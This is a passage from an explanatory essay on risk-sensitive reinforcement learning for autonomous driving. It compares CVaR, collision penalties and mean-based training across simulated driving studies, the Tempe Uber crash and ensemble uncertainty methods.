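If we subtract 0.9u(24) from both sides of the second line and divide by 0.1, we get the opposite of the first. So no collision penalty can make a risk-neutral car make the same choices as one that uses CVaR in both situations.

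This shows that CVaR does more than increase the penalty, but the difference is hard to defend, since few designers would want a car to endanger a pedestrian because its other trips went well.

Marthe and colleagues show that independence also limits what training can achieve. Step-by-step updates settle the best later action before the training procedure has worked out what else could have happened. For that to be safe, the ranking of later actions must not depend on the alternatives, which is the independence axiom, or on the reward already collected. They prove that in tasks of fixed length without discounting, only two kinds of continuous measure qualify: the mean and the exponential utility,

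U(Z) = (1/λ) × log E[exp(λZ)]

where a negative λ makes the car cautious. Learning full distributions does not add to the list. At λ = −0.001, keeping speed past the van scores about −129 and the car slows down, as it would with a plain penalty of about 148,000. With discounting, the exponential utility loses this property as well. The result favours the mean as something to train on. It leaves room for CVaR if the policy also receives the accumulated reward as an input.

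### What a reward can express

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* examines when a single reward is enough for every goal. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms guarantee a utility for each whole drive, but a learning system needs a reward for each step. A designer could always define that reward as the change in utility since the previous step, but it might then depend on everything that has happened so far. Bowling and colleagues look for a Markov reward, which depends only on the most recent step.

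They find that one more axiom is necessary and sufficient. Suppose someone prefers drive A to drive B, and the same opening step, such as a wait at a red light, is added to both. The addition may weaken the preference by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which can depend on the step, but it must do so for every pair of drives. Utilities then take the familiar form

u(step, then the rest of the drive) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(rest)

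and maximising expected return fits the preferences exactly. For anyone who accepts the five axioms, this is the strongest result in favour of the mean.

Bowling and colleagues also give an example of a goal that the axioms exclude. An agent receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If its goal is to maximize the mean of the total minus a large enough multiple of the variance, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. With equal odds, the multiple must exceed 2. A policy that doesn't take the first reward as input cannot do this, and no Markov reward makes this behavior optimal. Adding the first reward to the agent's observations solves the problem.

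Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a more general limit. If two Markov rewards with a discount factor of at least 0.5 rank every conceivable sequence of situations and actions in the same order, their returns can differ only by a constant and a scale factor. Economists often model risk aversion with a utility that rises more slowly as the payoff grows. The theorem implies that no Markov reward can turn the original return into its logarithm, or into the standard exponential or quadratic utility, because the extra value of a point would have to depend on how many points the car had already collected.

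The theorem is a weaker objection to using the mean than it may seem. It applies to utilities of the return, not to CVaR, and it does not cover raising the collision penalty, because a larger penalty changes how the drives rank. With a penalty of 5,000, a drive that earns 10,000 points before a crash ranks above a safe drive that earns 1,000. With a penalty of 500,990, it ranks far below the safe drive, as most people would want. The theorem also has an exception for environments in which every situation can be reached by only one route, as in the single choice beside the van. In those environments, a reward can reproduce any utility, but the designers need detailed knowledge of the environment to write it.

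Skalse and Abate also note that any policy that always takes the same action in the same situation is optimal under some Markov reward. For a policy of slowing down beside vans, the reward could be 1 for doing so and 0 for anything else. They set this aside because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward should also rank imperfect policies correctly. For known environments of limited size, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives efficient algorithms that check whether a Markov reward can express a task and construct one if it can.

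Optimizing CVaR itself becomes a problem of expected reward once the car tracks the reward it has collected and measures its shortfall from a fixed threshold. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) gives a general formula for the matching reward. For CVaR without discounting, that reward is the reduction in the shortfall at each step, and an ordinary value network could train on it. But the right threshold depends on the probabilities of all the outcomes, so designers have to search for it again when the streets change. An average is therefore enough even for CVaR in one known environment, but designers have to study that environment before they can write down the reward.

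### When learning the distribution changes nothing

A separate question is whether a car that ranks actions by the mean gains anything from learning the whole distribution. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* compares a learner that stores only expected values with one that stores distributions. Both start with the same averages and train on the same experience.

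When a learner that estimates expected return and one that estimates the full distribution of returns both use tables, the mean of each distribution equals the corresponding expected value after every update. This holds whether the distributions are exact or approximated with bins that span every possible return. The two learners therefore choose the same actions if they choose by the mean, and their estimates of the mean are equally noisy. The result also holds for linear functions of the observations if training adjusts the cumulative probabilities to reduce the squared Cramér distance. It fails if training adjusts the probability of each bin instead, and it can fail for neural networks.

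The experiments mostly agree. In a 12-by-12 grid world, the matched distributional learner performed identically to ordinary value learning when both used the same random seed. With linear functions, the value learner was faster at balancing a pole on a cart and at swinging up a two-part pendulum. With a small neural network, C51 generally did better than the value learner, although both eventually reached the same level.

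These results support using the mean in simple settings, where a distribution adds computation without improving decisions. They are not evidence against CVaR, which uses the part of the distribution that the mean discards. They also don't cover quantile methods, which can get the mean itself wrong. For example, the 200 quantiles miss the collision beside the van, so their mean is wrong.

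## What have driving experiments found?

Rezaee, Yadmellat and Chamorro (2021), at a Huawei research laboratory, ran the published experiment closest to the parked-van example. In *Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in the Presence of Uncertainty*, they trained simulated cars to drive over a pedestrian crossing where an object at the corner hides people about to step out. Some cars ranked actions by expected return, and others by the lower end of a learned return distribution.

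### A crossing with a hidden pedestrian

The network receives a map of the car's surroundings that marks the hidden areas, an image of the road layout, and the car's speed. Once a second it chooses a speed to aim for and a position in the lane. For each second without a collision, the reward is

r = 1 + v − a² − |l|

where v is the speed in m/s (if the car stays within the limit), a is the acceleration and l is the distance from the centre of the lane. A collision ends the drive with a reward of 0 for that step, so a crash costs the car only the reward from the rest of the drive. Braking at 4 m/s² for one second, on the other hand, costs 16 points, which is more than the car earns in a second at 9 m/s.

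The team modified two standard learning methods: DQN, which computes a value for each action, and SAC (soft actor-critic), which trains a separate policy network. Each had an ordinary version that learns averages, a version that learns quantiles but acts on their mean, and a pessimistic version that uses only the lowest quantile, both in training updates and while driving. Another pessimistic version predicts returns as if the car would repeat its current action for the rest of the drive.

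Three hand-written planners served as comparisons. The fixed planner holds the speed limit whatever happens. The naive planner brakes only for what it can see. The aware planner assumes that someone is in the hidden area, drives slowly enough to stop for them, and steers away from the obstruction to see more. The table gives the results at the crossing, averaged over eight training runs for each learned agent.

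| Agent or planner | Collision rate | Average speed (m/s) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 17.19% | 9.25 | 75.86 |
| SAC, quantiles, acting on the mean | 17.81% | 9.11 | 83.43 |
| SAC, lowest quantile | 6.38% | 7.03 | 103.01 |
| SAC, lowest quantile, repeated action | 41.96% | 9.81 | 109.93 |
| DQN | 24.29% | 8.13 | 102.50 |
| DQN, quantiles, acting on the mean (QR-DQN) | 16.7% | 7.46 | 105.24 |
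| DQN, lowest quantile | 10.1% | 5.68 | 104.97 |
| DQN, lowest quantile, repeated action | never moved | 0.0 | 21.01 |
| Fixed planner | 45.31% | 9.51 | 114.18 |
| Naive planner | 27.25% | 8.28 | 116.95 |
| Aware planner | 4.03% | 6.04 | 100.51 |

For SAC, learning the distribution made no difference to safety when the car acted on the mean. Acting on the lowest quantile cut collisions by nearly two thirds. The car also drove 24% more slowly on average, at 7.03 m/s instead of 9.25 m/s, which reduces its braking distance to 58% of what it would be at the higher speed. Plots of position and speed show that it approached the crossing much more slowly than the ordinary SAC car but drove at the same speed afterwards. Both cars had learned to move left before the crossing, which gave them a better view behind the obstruction.

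The rewards in the table suggest a flaw in the reward function. The naive planner earned the most, although it collided in more than a quarter of its drives, and the fixed planner came second with collisions in almost half. The aware planner earned less than either. An agent that maximised this expected reward perfectly might therefore drive rather like the naive planner, too dangerously to carry passengers.

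Ordinary SAC also earned a lower average reward than the pessimistic version, so it was far from maximising its own objective. Rezaee and colleagues attribute this mostly to the penalty for hard braking, since cars that approach fast have to brake harder. Because ordinary SAC was worse at the task both agents were judged on, the experiment does not cleanly compare two attitudes to risk. The researchers also chose not to tune the reward, to show that pessimism can replace tuning, so we don't know how SAC would have done with a proper collision penalty.

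In a second task, a barrier beside a curved road hid the way ahead, and in half the drives a car was stopped round the bend. Ordinary SAC collided in 37.56% of drives at 9.90 m/s, and pessimistic SAC in 3.71% at 4.15 m/s. The aware planner, which uses a few hand-written rules, had no collisions at 7.26 m/s, making it safer and faster than the best learned agent. At the crossing, the aware planner was slower than pessimistic SAC but safer and faster than pessimistic DQN.

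### The argument from the cliff

Rezaee and colleagues defend using the lowest quantile with a textbook problem in which an agent must cross a grid beside a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 20 for falling off, which ends the attempt. With probability p, a random step toward the cliff replaces the agent's chosen move. The short path runs along the edge, where one such step sends the agent over, while a longer path leaves room to recover.

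The longer path has the higher expected return when p is 0.1, but the short path does when p is 0.01. The researchers argue that an agent valuing each path by its worst outcome would take the longer path whatever p is. They accept that a larger penalty for falling could produce the same behaviour, but consider tuning that penalty impractical in a real system, which has many reward terms and unknown probabilities.

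The argument fails if taken literally, because several random steps in a row could push the agent off the cliff from the longer path too. It would also have incurred more step penalties by then, so the worst outcome of the longer path is no better. An agent that compares the paths by their lowest quantile will choose the longer one if such a run of bad luck is rare enough to fall below that quantile. But hitting the pedestrian beside the van may also be rare enough to fall below it, and the agent would then ignore that risk.

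### Turning across traffic

*Addressing Inherent Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Pollok and Knoll, 2019) tests a simulated car that starts from rest at a T-junction and has to turn left or right through traffic that has right of way. The other drivers are passive and brake for the car in half the drives, and are aggressive and don't brake in the rest. The car cannot tell in advance which kind it will meet. It receives a reward of +100 for completing the turn, −1,000 for a collision and −5 for every 0.2-second step.

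The team trained a DQN and a QR-DQN with 200 quantiles, both to maximise the mean. They then tested the QR-DQN a second time, using CVaR at α = 0.7 to choose actions. The table shows averages over four versions of the turn, with 10,000 test drives for each. Drives had a 14-second limit.

| Method | Collisions | Timed out | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 6.98% | 24.75% | 7.45 s |
| QR-DQN, mean | 1.68% | 0% | 5.16 s |
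| QR-DQN, CVaR | 0.70% | 0% | 6.19 s |

The largest improvement came from learning the distribution, before any risk measure was applied. QR-DQN did better than DQN even though both rank actions by average return, a pattern also seen in the Atari games. DQN's time-outs suggest that its training went wrong in one version of the turn, since timing out almost every time in one of the four versions would give an overall rate of about 25%.

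CVaR then more than halved the remaining collisions. Its crossing time was a second longer on average, but nearly all of that came from one version, a right turn into a line of closely spaced cars:

| Turn | QR-DQN, mean | QR-DQN, CVaR | QR-DQN, Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, lighter traffic | 0.61%, 4.76 s | 0.08%, 4.84 s | 0.09%, 4.88 s |
| Left, heavier traffic | 2.06%, 5.34 s | 1.08%, 5.43 s | 0.88%, 5.46 s |
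| Right, lighter traffic | 2.90%, 3.57 s | 1.64%, 3.67 s | 1.59%, 3.70 s |
| Right, into a line of cars | 1.15%, 6.98 s | 0%, 10.83 s | never crossed |

In the first three turns, CVaR added about a tenth of a second. In the fourth, the car waited almost four seconds longer with CVaR and had no collisions. With the Wang measure, it waited at the junction until time ran out on every drive. Bernhard and colleagues had chosen a mild Wang setting, which lowers the mean of a bell-shaped distribution by only 0.2 standard deviations. They had found in preliminary tests that the Wang measure was very sensitive to its setting and CVaR much less so.

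A single right turn illustrates the difference. After 1.2 seconds, QR-DQN's distribution for maximum acceleration has a high chance of a good return and a long tail of bad ones. Choosing by the mean, the car accelerates as hard as it can and crashes, whereas choosing by CVaR, it accelerates more gently and gets through.

An α of 0.7 adds only mild caution, roughly equivalent to making the collision penalty 1.4 times as large. The study did not train a QR-DQN with that larger penalty, so it is unclear whether the benefit came from CVaR itself or from penalizing collisions somewhat more.

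Even when every other driver was aggressive, CVaR reduced collisions from 2.10% to 1.18%. Bernhard and colleagues think the spread in predicted returns in this setting reflected the network's imperfect training rather than chance in the traffic. If they are right, the risk measure also protected against the network's mistakes.

### Caution that can change after training

Bernhard and colleagues applied CVaR to a network trained for the mean. In *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019) argued that this shouldn't work, because the network's predictions are for a risk-neutral car. The halved collision rate at the T-junction suggests the mismatch can be tolerable in practice. Tang and colleagues instead gave their network α as an extra input and drew a new α for every training drive, so that one network learned policies with different degrees of risk aversion.

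The experiments tested the method on unprotected left turns and merging, with a reward of −50 for a collision and a reward for success that shrank with time. An earlier, simpler attempt raised the collision penalty, for instance to −1,000, but the resulting cars were so timid that they often did not attempt the manoeuvre. This is one of the few direct reports of what happens when designers only increase the penalty.

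After training, the researchers tested the network in faster and denser traffic than it had trained on. In the left turn, cars with α at 0.3 or below completed all 100 drives in each of six altered conditions. Among the standard methods that learn only averages, DDPG crashed in 6% to 20% of drives and PPO in 15% to 49%. C51 and D4PG, distributional methods that act on the mean, crashed in 1% to 14%.

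The cautious cars did less well at merging. With α at 0.02, they had almost no collisions in the altered traffic but completed only 1% to 7% of merges, because they mostly waited until time ran out. With α at 0.6, they completed 70% to 94% and crashed in 0% to 2%. DDPG completed 95% to 99% and crashed in 1% to 5%, so a team that prioritized completing merges could reasonably prefer it.

Tang and colleagues describe each return distribution by a mean and a variance, which in effect assumes a bell curve. A bell curve can't show a crash as a separate outcome, but the chance of a crash makes the curve wider. For keeping speed past the van, the standard deviation is about 158, and the matching bell curve has a 1% CVaR of about −417, not far from the true −491. On this measure, a mean and a variance can be more accurate than 200 quantiles.

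The paper's printed formula for CVaR appears to mistakenly use α in place of the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution. If the code did the same, setting α to 0.02 gave the CVaR at about 51%, and setting it to 1 gave the CVaR at about 84% rather than the mean. That would help explain why cars with a very low α still completed their left turns, while those trained with a penalty of −1,000 did not set off.

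Kamran and colleagues also drew a new α for each training drive, using IQN. Their car crosses or merges at junctions with a blocked view, and a hand-written safety layer checks every action. The check assumes, among other things, that a vehicle is approaching at top speed from the nearest hidden spot. If the car could neither stop in time nor clear the junction under these assumptions, the safety layer replaces the learned action with an emergency manoeuvre. The reward was +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for an action that failed the check. No policy had a collision in the tests, so the remaining risk to learn about was that the safety layer would override an action.

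The table gives the average crossing time, followed by an interference score based on the squared jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) of the emergency manoeuvres. In the first column, the car's sensors are perfect and 30% of other drivers yield. In the other two, the sensors are noisy, and 30% or 70% yield.

| Policy | Perfect sensors, 30% yield | Noisy sensors, 30% yield | Noisy sensors, 70% yield |
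|---|---|---|---|
| IQN, fastest α | 9.80 s, 25.0 | 8.80 s, 43.1 | 9.94 s, 33.3 |
| IQN, most comfortable α | 11.73 s, 10.0 | 11.08 s, 25.5 | 12.16 s, 18.8 |
| DQN | 20.00 s, 10.8 | 21.40 s, 14.2 | 21.25 s, 20.1 |
| Rule-based | 7.69 s, 83.6 | 7.75 s, 92.3 | 7.74 s, 103.1 |

The rule-based policy always takes the fastest action that passes the check, so the safety layer interferes often. Lowering α made the IQN car slower and smoother, as intended. At its most comfortable settings, the car needed 72% to 88% less interference than the rule-based policy but took 43% to 57% longer to cross.

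DQN was by far the slowest. It maximises the mean, as IQN does at α = 1, and IQN became faster as α rose toward 1, so a difference in risk sensitivity cannot explain why DQN took twice as long. The more likely explanation is that DQN learned the task less well. Kamran and colleagues picked the best of ten α settings for each measure after seeing the results, which gives IQN a slight advantage over methods that had only one setting.

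### A small car on rough ground

In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained a physical tenth-scale car to drive as fast as possible around an outdoor figure-eight course. The reward was the car's speed toward the next checkpoint, and crashes and rollovers counted as failures. The car learned on the course itself, where each failure can damage it and requires a person to reset it, so the researchers counted failures during training.

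RACER learns return distributions with bins, as C51 does, and trains the policy to maximize the average of the worst 10% or so of returns. It uses several networks instead of one, so that their disagreement widens the predicted distribution in unfamiliar situations. It starts with a low speed limit and raises it only as the predictions become less uncertain.

On the real course, RACER had two failures in training, both at low speed, and reached 3.32 m/s. A system based on ordinary SAC had four, two of them above 2 m/s, and reached 2.92 m/s. Those counts are too small to prove much, but simulations with five training runs per method showed a much clearer difference:

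| Method | Failures, flat ground | Final speed, flat ground | Failures, bumpy ground | Final speed, bumpy ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 m/s | 363 | 4.23 m/s |
| SAC with an adaptive failure penalty | 273 | 5.93 m/s | 315 | 4.24 m/s |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 m/s | 100 | 4.59 m/s |
| RACER without the added model uncertainty | 122 | 6.1 m/s | 165 | 4.60 m/s |
| RACER without the rising speed limit | 108 | 6.92 m/s | 152 | 4.67 m/s |

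Here the cautious agent was also faster. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that rare failures produce very large errors in a network that learns averages by minimising squared error, and that these errors spoil its other estimates, so an agent that fails less often has fewer of them. But performance dropped sharply when the agent considered only the worst 5% of returns or an even smaller share.

The method in the second row is relevant to the argument about penalties. It automatically adjusts the failure penalty during training to keep failures near a chosen rate, and it barely improved on plain SAC. But the task suits a cautious learner unusually well. Speed and safety partly go together, because a car that rolls over can't continue the run. By contrast, a car passing a parked van puts someone else at risk to save itself time.

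### Studies from autumn 2026

Recent work rarely tests a risk measure alone. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) combines CVaR with a safety filter for simulated junctions without traffic lights. Five networks each predict a return distribution with 32 quantiles, and training maximises their average CVaR at α = 0.25. The filter then changes the chosen steering and acceleration only as much as needed to keep a minimum distance from other vehicles and the road edge. It becomes stricter when the five networks disagree or predict widely spread bad outcomes, and more lenient when they are confident. The reward includes +50 for arriving and −50 for a collision, with smaller terms for progress, smoothness and keeping clear of other vehicles.

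The researchers tested the system, RUDC, on ordinary junction crossings and on left turns in traffic about 50% denser. Each cell below gives the share of drives that ended in a collision or a serious traffic violation, followed by the average speed.

| Method | Ordinary crossings | Dense left turns |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.1%, 8.5 m/s | 35.3%, 8.7 m/s |
| Distributional SAC | 14.6%, 8.3 m/s | 21.6%, 7.7 m/s |
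| SAC with an adaptive safety penalty | 12.4%, 7.6 m/s | 23.1%, 8.1 m/s |
| Unrolling Safety Layer | 11.5%, 8.7 m/s | 16.5%, 8.4 m/s |
| Recovery RL | 15.0%, 6.5 m/s | 15.8%, 5.4 m/s |
| RUDC, first filter | 4.5%, 7.3 m/s | 7.9%, 6.7 m/s |
| RUDC, second filter | 5.8%, 7.1 m/s | 8.8%, 7.4 m/s |

RUDC was safer than every other method and about 15% slower than plain SAC on ordinary crossings. Its lower speed can't fully explain its safety, because Recovery RL, which hands control to a backup policy when it detects danger, was even slower but had at least twice as many violations as the first version of RUDC. Recovery RL also got stuck in more than 40% of its drives, compared with 3% to 6% for RUDC.

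The adaptive penalty did better here than in the RACER simulations, cutting SAC's violations by 41% on ordinary crossings. Li and colleagues still found RUDC much safer at a similar speed. But RUDC differs from the penalty method in its filter and five networks as well as its use of CVaR, so the comparison doesn't measure how much CVaR contributed.

Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *RiSE-Drive*, published in November 2026, bring CVaR to a system that drives from camera images. An existing planner called DrivoR proposes 64 possible paths, and RiSE-Drive replaces only the part that chooses among them. For each path it imagines four ways the scene might develop, predicts a long-term outcome for each, and summarises the possible outcomes in ten quantiles. It learns these predictions from target scores rather than by trial and error with a reward. With the published settings, the ranking works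 out as

score = 0.5 × mean + 0.5 × CVaR − 0.1 × spread

where CVaR uses the worst 20% of outcomes and the spread is the standard deviation across the four imagined futures. It is therefore close to an equal mixture of the mean and CVaR.

The researchers used NAVSIM and HUGSIM. NAVSIM replays recorded drives and scores the path the system would have taken. In HUGSIM, the system drives through photorealistic reconstructions of real streets, and its actions change the images it receives next. All scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

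| Test | Measure | DrivoR | RiSE-Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, first version | Overall | 93.1 | 94.2 |
| | No at-fault collision | 98.9 | 99.5 |
| | Progress | 89.1 | 88.7 |
| NAVSIM, second version, hard scenes | Overall | 48.3 | 51.3 |
| | No at-fault collision, altered scenes | 90.2 | 91.5 |
| | Progress, altered scenes | 70.0 | 68.7 |
| HUGSIM | Overall | 35.7 | 39.5 |
| | Route completed | 49.8 | 50.1 |

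On the first NAVSIM test, the human drivers' paths score 94.8, and RiSE-Drive closes most of the remaining gap to that score. It cut the points lost to collisions by about half, with very little loss of progress. On HUGSIM, RiSE-Drive completed slightly more of its routes than DrivoR did. Its overall score rose most on the routes classed as extreme, from 32.5 to 39.2.

Unlike most of these studies, Zhao and colleagues also report how much each part of the system contributed. They started from a stripped-down scorer and added the parts one at a time, which raised the overall score on the hard NAVSIM scenes from 45.6 to 51.3. Simulating different futures and following each path through them accounted for 3.6 of those 5.7 points, predicting a distribution for 1.4, and ranking by risk instead of by the mean for 0.7. The scores have no error bars, so the 0.7-point gain could partly be luck. On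 these figures, the choice of risk measure matters much less than how well the system predicts what will happen.

The third recent paper, *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), questions whether a single α is a good way to express caution. It points out that earlier systems fix α for a whole training drive and then adjust it by hand or with a formula on the road, so training never includes a change in caution partway through a drive. CVaR also ignores all outcomes better than the chosen worst share.

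Their method, PAIQN, gives each quantile its own weight. During training, it draws random weights at each decision, so the agent tries actions that suit many attitudes to risk. Once trained, the agent scores each action under the least favourable weighting from a permitted set and takes the one with the best score. This score is closely related to CVaR. It would equal CVaR at α if the only limit on the set were that no quantile may count for more than 1/α times its normal share. Designers who use PAIQN have to choose the permitted set instead of α.

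Zhang and colleagues prove that the random weights cause no lasting bias in training, because their deviation from equal weights shrinks toward zero. By the thousandth step, the deviation is below a thousandth of its initial size, so unless that initial size is very large, the agent gets most of its varied practice at the start. The proof also leaves an error that does not shrink, because the number of quantiles is limited. For 200 quantiles and returns as far apart as those beside the van, the proof allows an error of about 25 points per update, when the two actions differ by 0.99.

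The method reportedly led to fewer collisions and more completed trips across several simulated environments and types of vehicle. The main example is an unmanned boat avoiding obstacles and hidden whirlpools, so it is less certain how much the method helps on a street.

### Did the safer cars just drive more slowly?

A car can nearly always reduce its collisions by slowing down, and it doesn't need a return distribution to do that. We therefore want to know whether a risk-averse agent crashes less than a risk-neutral one that drives equally fast. None of these studies was designed to test this, for instance by adjusting the risk-neutral agent until the speeds matched. But most report both safety and speed, so we can look for agents that happened to drive at similar speeds and compare them.

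| Study | Without a risk measure | With a risk measure | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaee and colleagues, crossing | 16.7% at 7.46 m/s | 6.38% at 7.03 m/s | Learning method (DQN or SAC) |
| Bernhard and colleagues, three of four turns | 1.86% in 4.56 s | 0.93% in 4.65 s | Nothing |
| Li and colleagues, dense left turns | 21.6% at 7.7 m/s | 8.8% at 7.4 m/s | Safety filter, five networks |
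| Stachowicz and Levine, flat ground | 287 failures, 5.87 m/s | 69 failures, 6.81 m/s | Speed limits, several networks |

The T-junction experiment gives the best evidence, because the same trained network drove in both cases and only the rule for choosing actions changed. Over the three turns in the table, CVaR halved collisions and lengthened the crossing time by 2%, or a tenth of a second. That delay seems too small to explain the drop in collisions. However, the comparison favours CVaR by leaving out the fourth turn, where CVaR was much slower, and I would not generalise far from one simulated junction.

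Average speed is also a crude measure for this purpose. The pessimistic SAC car at the pedestrian crossing slowed down before the crossing and not after it, as a good driver would. A car that lost the same time by driving slowly on an empty road would have the same average speed and more collisions. A fairer test would vary the caution of both kinds of agent and compare their curves of collisions against travel time. Kamran and colleagues varied α in this way, as did Stachowicz and Levine, but neither group had a matching curve for a risk-neutral agent with different penalties.

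### How rare were the crashes?

All the driving results above except the tenth-scale car's come from simulations or replayed recordings, and crashes are common in nearly all of them. The lowest average crash rate at the T-junction was 0.70%. At that rate, someone who made one such turn a day would crash about every five months. On American roads, a vehicle is in a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles.

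The tests are also too small to detect rare crashes. When a car has no collisions in n independent drives, its true crash rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Tang and colleagues' cautious cars had no collisions in each set of 100 left turns, so their crash rate could still be 3%. The 10,000 collision-free right turns with CVaR at the T-junction rule out only rates above about one in 3,300. A team would need about 1.3 billion passes without a collision to show that a car hits a pedestrian no more than once in 420 million passes, the rough figure for parked vehicles on American streets.

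High crash rates also make the learning problem easier. QR-DQN's average collision probability at the T-junction was 1.68%, enough to fill about three of the network's 200 quantiles and so affect the lower tail that CVaR uses. A collision with a probability of one in a thousand, as beside the van, would be too rare to appear in any of the quantiles, so CVaR could not account for it.

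## What if the rare event is missing from the training data?

The researchers made dangerous events frequent in the simulated driving experiments. Suppose instead that a team trains its car in a simulator where pedestrians cross only at crosswalks. Nobody ever steps out from behind the parked van, so keeping speed always returns +10. No risk measure or collision penalty can then make the car slow down, whether the network learns a mean or a whole distribution.

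This is worse than happening to see no collision in 1,000 passes. The teams in that position could keep driving until a collision appeared in their data, but more passes in a simulator without such pedestrians would teach the network nothing more about them.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's automated driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because she was not at a crosswalk and "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

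The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or move along the neighbouring lane. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back the brakes for one second, a delay Uber had built in to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. The car hit her at 39 mph.

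The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. The report also describes a gap in the software's design, which it does not trace to missing training data. But the effect on the prediction was similar to that of missing data, because the software was not designed to expect a person to cross there. Local crash records would not have revealed the gap, since they listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries on that stretch in ten years.

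The changing classifications were themselves a warning. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet (74 metres) away and had changed its classification twice. Steady braking at about 2.7 m/s² from that point would have stopped it in time, and the software's limit was 7 m/s². A car programmed to slow down whenever its classification of an object kept changing might have avoided the crash, even if its software did not account for jaywalking.

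### Disagreement as a sign of ignorance

One way to detect where a network lacks relevant training data is to train several networks, called an ensemble, on the same task and compare their estimates. Each network starts from different random weights and trains on a different random sample of the data. Their estimates should be similar where the data are plentiful and are more likely to differ where the data are thin, so the spread of the estimates is a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

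Networks can still agree by accident in situations that none of them has seen. Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, used an existing technique that makes this less likely. The estimate of the k-th network is

Q_k(s, a) = f_k(s, a) + β × p_k(s, a)

where f_k is a network that learns and p_k is a second network whose random weights never change. In familiar situations, f_k learns to cancel out the random part. In unfamiliar ones it does not, and the random parts keep the estimates apart. The number β sets how strongly they do so.

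They trained a simulated car to cross a junction among vehicles with desired speeds of 8 to 12 m/s. They measured disagreement among ten networks as the standard deviation of their estimates divided by the mean. In familiar traffic, 99% of the chosen actions scored below 0.15, so they set the limit at 0.2. The car could not choose an action above the limit, and if every action was above it, the car braked hard to give way. This prevented all collisions in the 100 test drives in familiar traffic. When the researchers raised the other vehicles' speed to as much as 20 m/s, the limit prevented most collisions.

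### Ensemble Quantile Networks

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, combined this approach with IQN, so that each of the ten networks predicts a whole return distribution. The resulting method, EQN, can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. It measures aleatoric uncertainty by averaging the ten distributions quantile by quantile and taking the spread of the result. It measures epistemic uncertainty by taking the spread of the ten distributions' means.

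The simulated vehicle is a 12-metre truck approaching a junction where something blocks its view of crossing cars. Once a second it chooses to stop, hold its speed or go. It receives +10 for getting across and −10 for a collision or a near miss. The crossing cars drive at 10 to 15 m/s and never brake for the truck. If either kind of uncertainty exceeds its limit, the truck stops before the junction if it still can. The table shows results in dense traffic like that used in training, averaged over five training runs with 1,000 test drives each.

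| Agent | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| IQN, mean | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| IQN, CVaR at α = 0.5 | 0.6% | 37.0 s |
| EQN, no limits | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| EQN, aleatoric limit 1.5 | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| EQN, aleatoric limit 1.0 | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| EQN, aleatoric limit 1.5 and epistemic limit 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

In the last three rows, tightening the aleatoric limit from 1.5 to 1.0 removed the remaining collisions but made the truck 24 seconds slower. Adding a limit on disagreement also removed them and slowed the truck by less than two seconds. Some of the collisions evidently came from situations that were rare in the networks' training data and could be detected from the ensemble's disagreement.

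Hoel and colleagues then raised the top speed of the crossing cars in steps from 15 to 25 m/s. They started the truck close to the junction, where it could see the cars, to exclude the effect of the blocked view. Collisions rose sharply with speed when there was no limit on disagreement. A strict enough limit kept collisions close to zero, but more drives timed out because the truck did not cross within 100 seconds. An ensemble that was too small, or whose random parts were too weak, missed much of the danger.

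The backup plan applies only if the truck can still stop before the junction. Otherwise, the truck follows the network's recommendation, even though the ensemble has just marked it as unreliable. Hoel and colleagues expect a real vehicle to need a separate safety layer underneath. They set their limits in units of return, so a team that changes the reward function has to set them again. The experiment varied only one unfamiliar condition, the speed of cars in plain view.

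### When all the networks agree and are wrong

The parked van is harder for an ensemble than a speeding car. If a thousand passes include no collision, neither does any sample of them, so all ten networks learn that keeping speed returns +10. The random parts do not help, because the networks have trained on many vans and learned to cancel those parts out. The ensemble therefore reports no epistemic uncertainty.

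A single collision would change this. In both studies, each experience enters each network's memory with probability one half. About five of the ten networks would therefore train on the collision, along with roughly 500 other passes, and estimate the value of keeping speed at about 0. The others would still estimate +10. The standard deviation across the ten estimates would be about 5, which is easy to detect.

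An ensemble can therefore flag a situation that looks unfamiliar, but not an outcome that has never followed a familiar situation in the training data. If that data includes no pedestrians in the middle of the road, the ensemble's predictions may well disagree strongly once one is in view and make the car brake, but the car will already have missed the chance to approach slowly.

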